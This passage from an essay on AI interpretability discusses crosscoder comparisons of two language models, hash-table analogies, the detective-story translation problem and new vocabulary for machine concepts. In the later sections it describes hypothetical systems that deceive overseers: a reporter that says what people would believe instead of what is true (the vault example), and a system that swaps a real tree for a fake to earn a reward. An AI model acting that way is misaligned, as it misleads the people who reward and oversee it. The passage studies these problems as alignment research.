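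Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of similar size. One feature found only in Qwen controlled how much Qwen censored its answers and followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one found only in Llama made Llama assert American superiority. To check whether such features were exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map from one model's activity to the other's, used the map to carry each feature across, and strengthened the feature in both models. Another AI system judged how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved parts were more likely to lack a similar effect in the other model than the most one-sided features from a standard crosscoder were.

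These are good results because they reveal differences that nobody had thought to look for, but those differences are between concepts. A political stance is a familiar kind of concept, and people could easily name both features.

A dictionary might not show a difference of type because, like Schut and colleagues' method for AlphaZero, it can find only directions, each present to some degree. Suppose a network records the order of events by strength, with the latest event at full strength and the one before at a tenth. If the museum hangs a copy and later puts the original back, the network's activity contains "original" at full strength and "copy" at a tenth. Even if a dictionary listed both features correctly, a researcher might conclude that the canvas is mostly original and slightly a copy, when the amounts represent the order of events.

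It is unclear how common such codes are. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes clearly non-linear "onion" representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. It reports no known case, as of August 2025, of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a variable that affected its output.

Researchers could look for another format in the activity that a dictionary fails to explain. If part of that activity stayed unexplained however many features they added, and removing that part made the model much worse at some task, the model would be using something the dictionary cannot express well. They would then have to find out whether it was a new type of abstraction or a familiar one encoded in an unfamiliar way.

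### An unknown data structure

Benson-Tilsen's *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations* (2024) illustrates how hard that last step could be. In its scenario, explorers find a working alien computer and try to work out what data structure its program uses. They can watch every change in the computer's memory, and the structure is simple enough for people to understand, but nobody has yet thought of anything like it.

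Benson-Tilsen compares them to someone who has never heard of a hash table, a common way for programs to store records and find them quickly. The program turns each record's name into a number and uses the number to choose a slot. For instance, it could add up the alphabet positions of the name's letters, divide by the number of slots, and use the remainder. "Ben" gives 2 + 5 + 14 = 21 and "Fido" gives 6 + 9 + 4 + 15 = 34. In a table with 10 slots, Ben's record goes in slot 1 and Fido's in slot 4. In a table with 11 slots, Ben's goes in slot 10 and Fido's in slot 1.

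Someone who watched slot 1 of a hash table would find that it correlates with Ben on one occasion and with Fido on another. More measurements would produce more such correlations, but the observer would still need the idea of calculating a location from a name. They could even train a program to predict the memory's next state without knowing what a hash table is. For Benson-Tilsen, understanding a hash table also involves being able to build one from scratch, use the idea elsewhere and explain it to someone else.

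The suggested solution is to spend less time studying the alien machine's memory and more time programming computers to do something useful. People who do this will probably invent a hash table when they eventually need one, and can then recognise it in the alien machine. The equivalent for minds is to study how we ourselves think.

This advice is sensible when people can reach the missing idea on their own, as the puzzle assumes, but it would not help with a type of abstraction that human minds cannot use. Reading the memory is also sometimes less hopeless than the puzzle suggests. *Digging For Data Structures*, by Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, presents Laika, a program that finds data structures in a snapshot of a computer's memory without seeing the code. Laika relies on most programs filling memory with many copies of a few templates.

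But Laika works because its designers already knew what sort of regularity to look for. Sparse autoencoders also look for a structure chosen in advance, in their case directions. They are useful if features are directions, but finding directions is only weak evidence that a network contains nothing else.

### Finding a simple concept in a richer model

Unlike the explorers, who have a structure but lack the concept, people who want to give an AI system a goal have a concept and need to find its counterpart in the system. Wentworth's *Toy Problem* poses this problem for detective stories. A simple program sorts books by topic, and one of its groups is clearly detective stories. A much better language model presumably has a more accurate concept of a detective story. The task is to use the simple program's group to get detective stories from the language model without inheriting the program's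 mistakes.

The obvious method is to generate many stories and keep those that the simple program accepts. Suppose the language model writes 1,000 stories, of which 100 are detective stories, and the simple program accepts 90 of these and 45 of the others. A third of the accepted stories are not detective stories, however well the language model understands the genre. If the system instead searched for the story that the simple program scores highest, it might produce a page full of words like "clue" and "alibi".

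A reader suggested choosing the group in the language model that overlaps most with the simple program's group. Wentworth replied that measuring the overlap requires a common space, and that a richer model will probably use different features. If both models sort the same finite list of books, we can measure the overlap by counting the books that two groups share. But the language model may not sort books into groups at all, and the simple program's mistakes could make the wrong group overlap most.

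Another suggestion was to find the direction for detective stories in a small language model, map it linearly into a larger one, and see whether strengthening it there produces detective stories. Jiralerspong and Bricken did something similar with flattery. They found a direction that made Llama flatter its users, translated it to Qwen using the features their crosscoder shared between the two models, and got very similar behaviour. This is encouraging because they had found the direction without using the crosscoder. But it does not solve Wentworth's problem of ending up with a more accurate concept than the original.

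Wentworth expects a language model that matches the data well to contain something equivalent to the group, because the pattern is in the books themselves. This expectation is reasonable for a genre. If translation worked for genres but kept failing for concepts that follow individuals through time, such as "the same detective in a later book", we would have some evidence of a mismatch of types. The failures would have to persist with better maps and more examples, since a poor map could also cause them.

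### What is true and what people would believe

Even when a translation seems to work, it may pick out the wrong concept. In Christiano and colleagues' example of a diamond in a vault, training might produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, instead of a direct translator, which reports what the system's predictor has worked out. They consider several ways to prevent this, and for each they find a case where it might fail.

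One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, and get every case right. It would still miss a theft that relied on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

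Another proposal is to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation. The direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to compute everything a person would infer. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising than their earlier ideas, though the simulator may still use less computation if the training cases are easy for a person to work out.

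They also consider favouring reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's calculation, before it has produced the video. But the predictor may calculate what people will believe before it calculates what is true. For example, a robber might rig the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. From this plan, the predictor can calculate that people will think the diamond is safe before it has calculated whether they are right.

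The alignment researcher Leo Gao, in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023), makes a similar distinction for "tree". People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can pass. A system that learns to predict what people say or write needs to model this procedure, including its mistakes. It has much less need for the concept of what is actually a tree. Gao tentatively describes that concept as the one people would reach if they kept improving theirs in ways they endorse, for instance by studying biology, but adds that this process might never settle on one answer.

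A reader objected that training in the real world would teach a system the right concept, because a person could reward it for cutting down actual trees. Gao answered that the system could cut down the tree and leave a papier-mâché one in its place, and the person would still be fooled. Asking the system for "the actual thing" doesn't solve the problem either. Gao imagines someone who knows exactly what we mean by a tree, in a room with a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. That person would still have to find a tree among the molecules.

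Gao mainly hopes that "actually a tree" will be useful to the system for its own predictions, or easy to derive from concepts that are. This seems likely for trees. A real tree grows and drops leaves, and it burns differently from a papier-mâché one, so a system that predicts more than people's opinions should benefit from distinguishing them. This seems less likely for a fact with few effects beyond people's opinions, such as which of two identical canvases is the original.

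Researchers could show a system real trees and convincing fakes, knowing which are which, and check whether its internal activity matches what the objects really are, what people judge them to be, or both. If it matches both, an interchange intervention could test which of the two controls the system's behavior. If it matches only people's judgments, the system may never have needed the other concept, so researchers would have to train it on cases where the difference matters. Only a failure that persisted after this training, and extended to other concepts that depend on how a thing came to exist, would suggest that the system lacks a type of abstraction.

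### New words for machine concepts

All these methods try to match a system's concepts with ones people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should also coin new words, some for precise human concepts that we want to teach machines and others for machine concepts that we need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

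Two demonstrations show that a new word can give people useful control over a language model. A new word for length lets users control how long the model's answers are, and a new word for diversity lets them get more varied answers. However, people already had the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about whether people can learn a concept that only the machine has.

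Having a word for a concept also does not guarantee understanding it, since people can use a word like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" without knowing what it refers to. A better test would be to teach people a word for a machine concept and then ask them to apply it to new cases without the machine's help. Researchers could also ask them to predict what the machine will do when the word applies, and to explain the word to someone else, as Benson-Tilsen's standard of understanding requires.

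If people passed, they would have lacked only a concept. If they learned most of the new words but kept failing with one family, those words might name abstractions of a type that people cannot use. People could still talk about those abstractions and ask the machine when one applies, but they would have to trust its answers.
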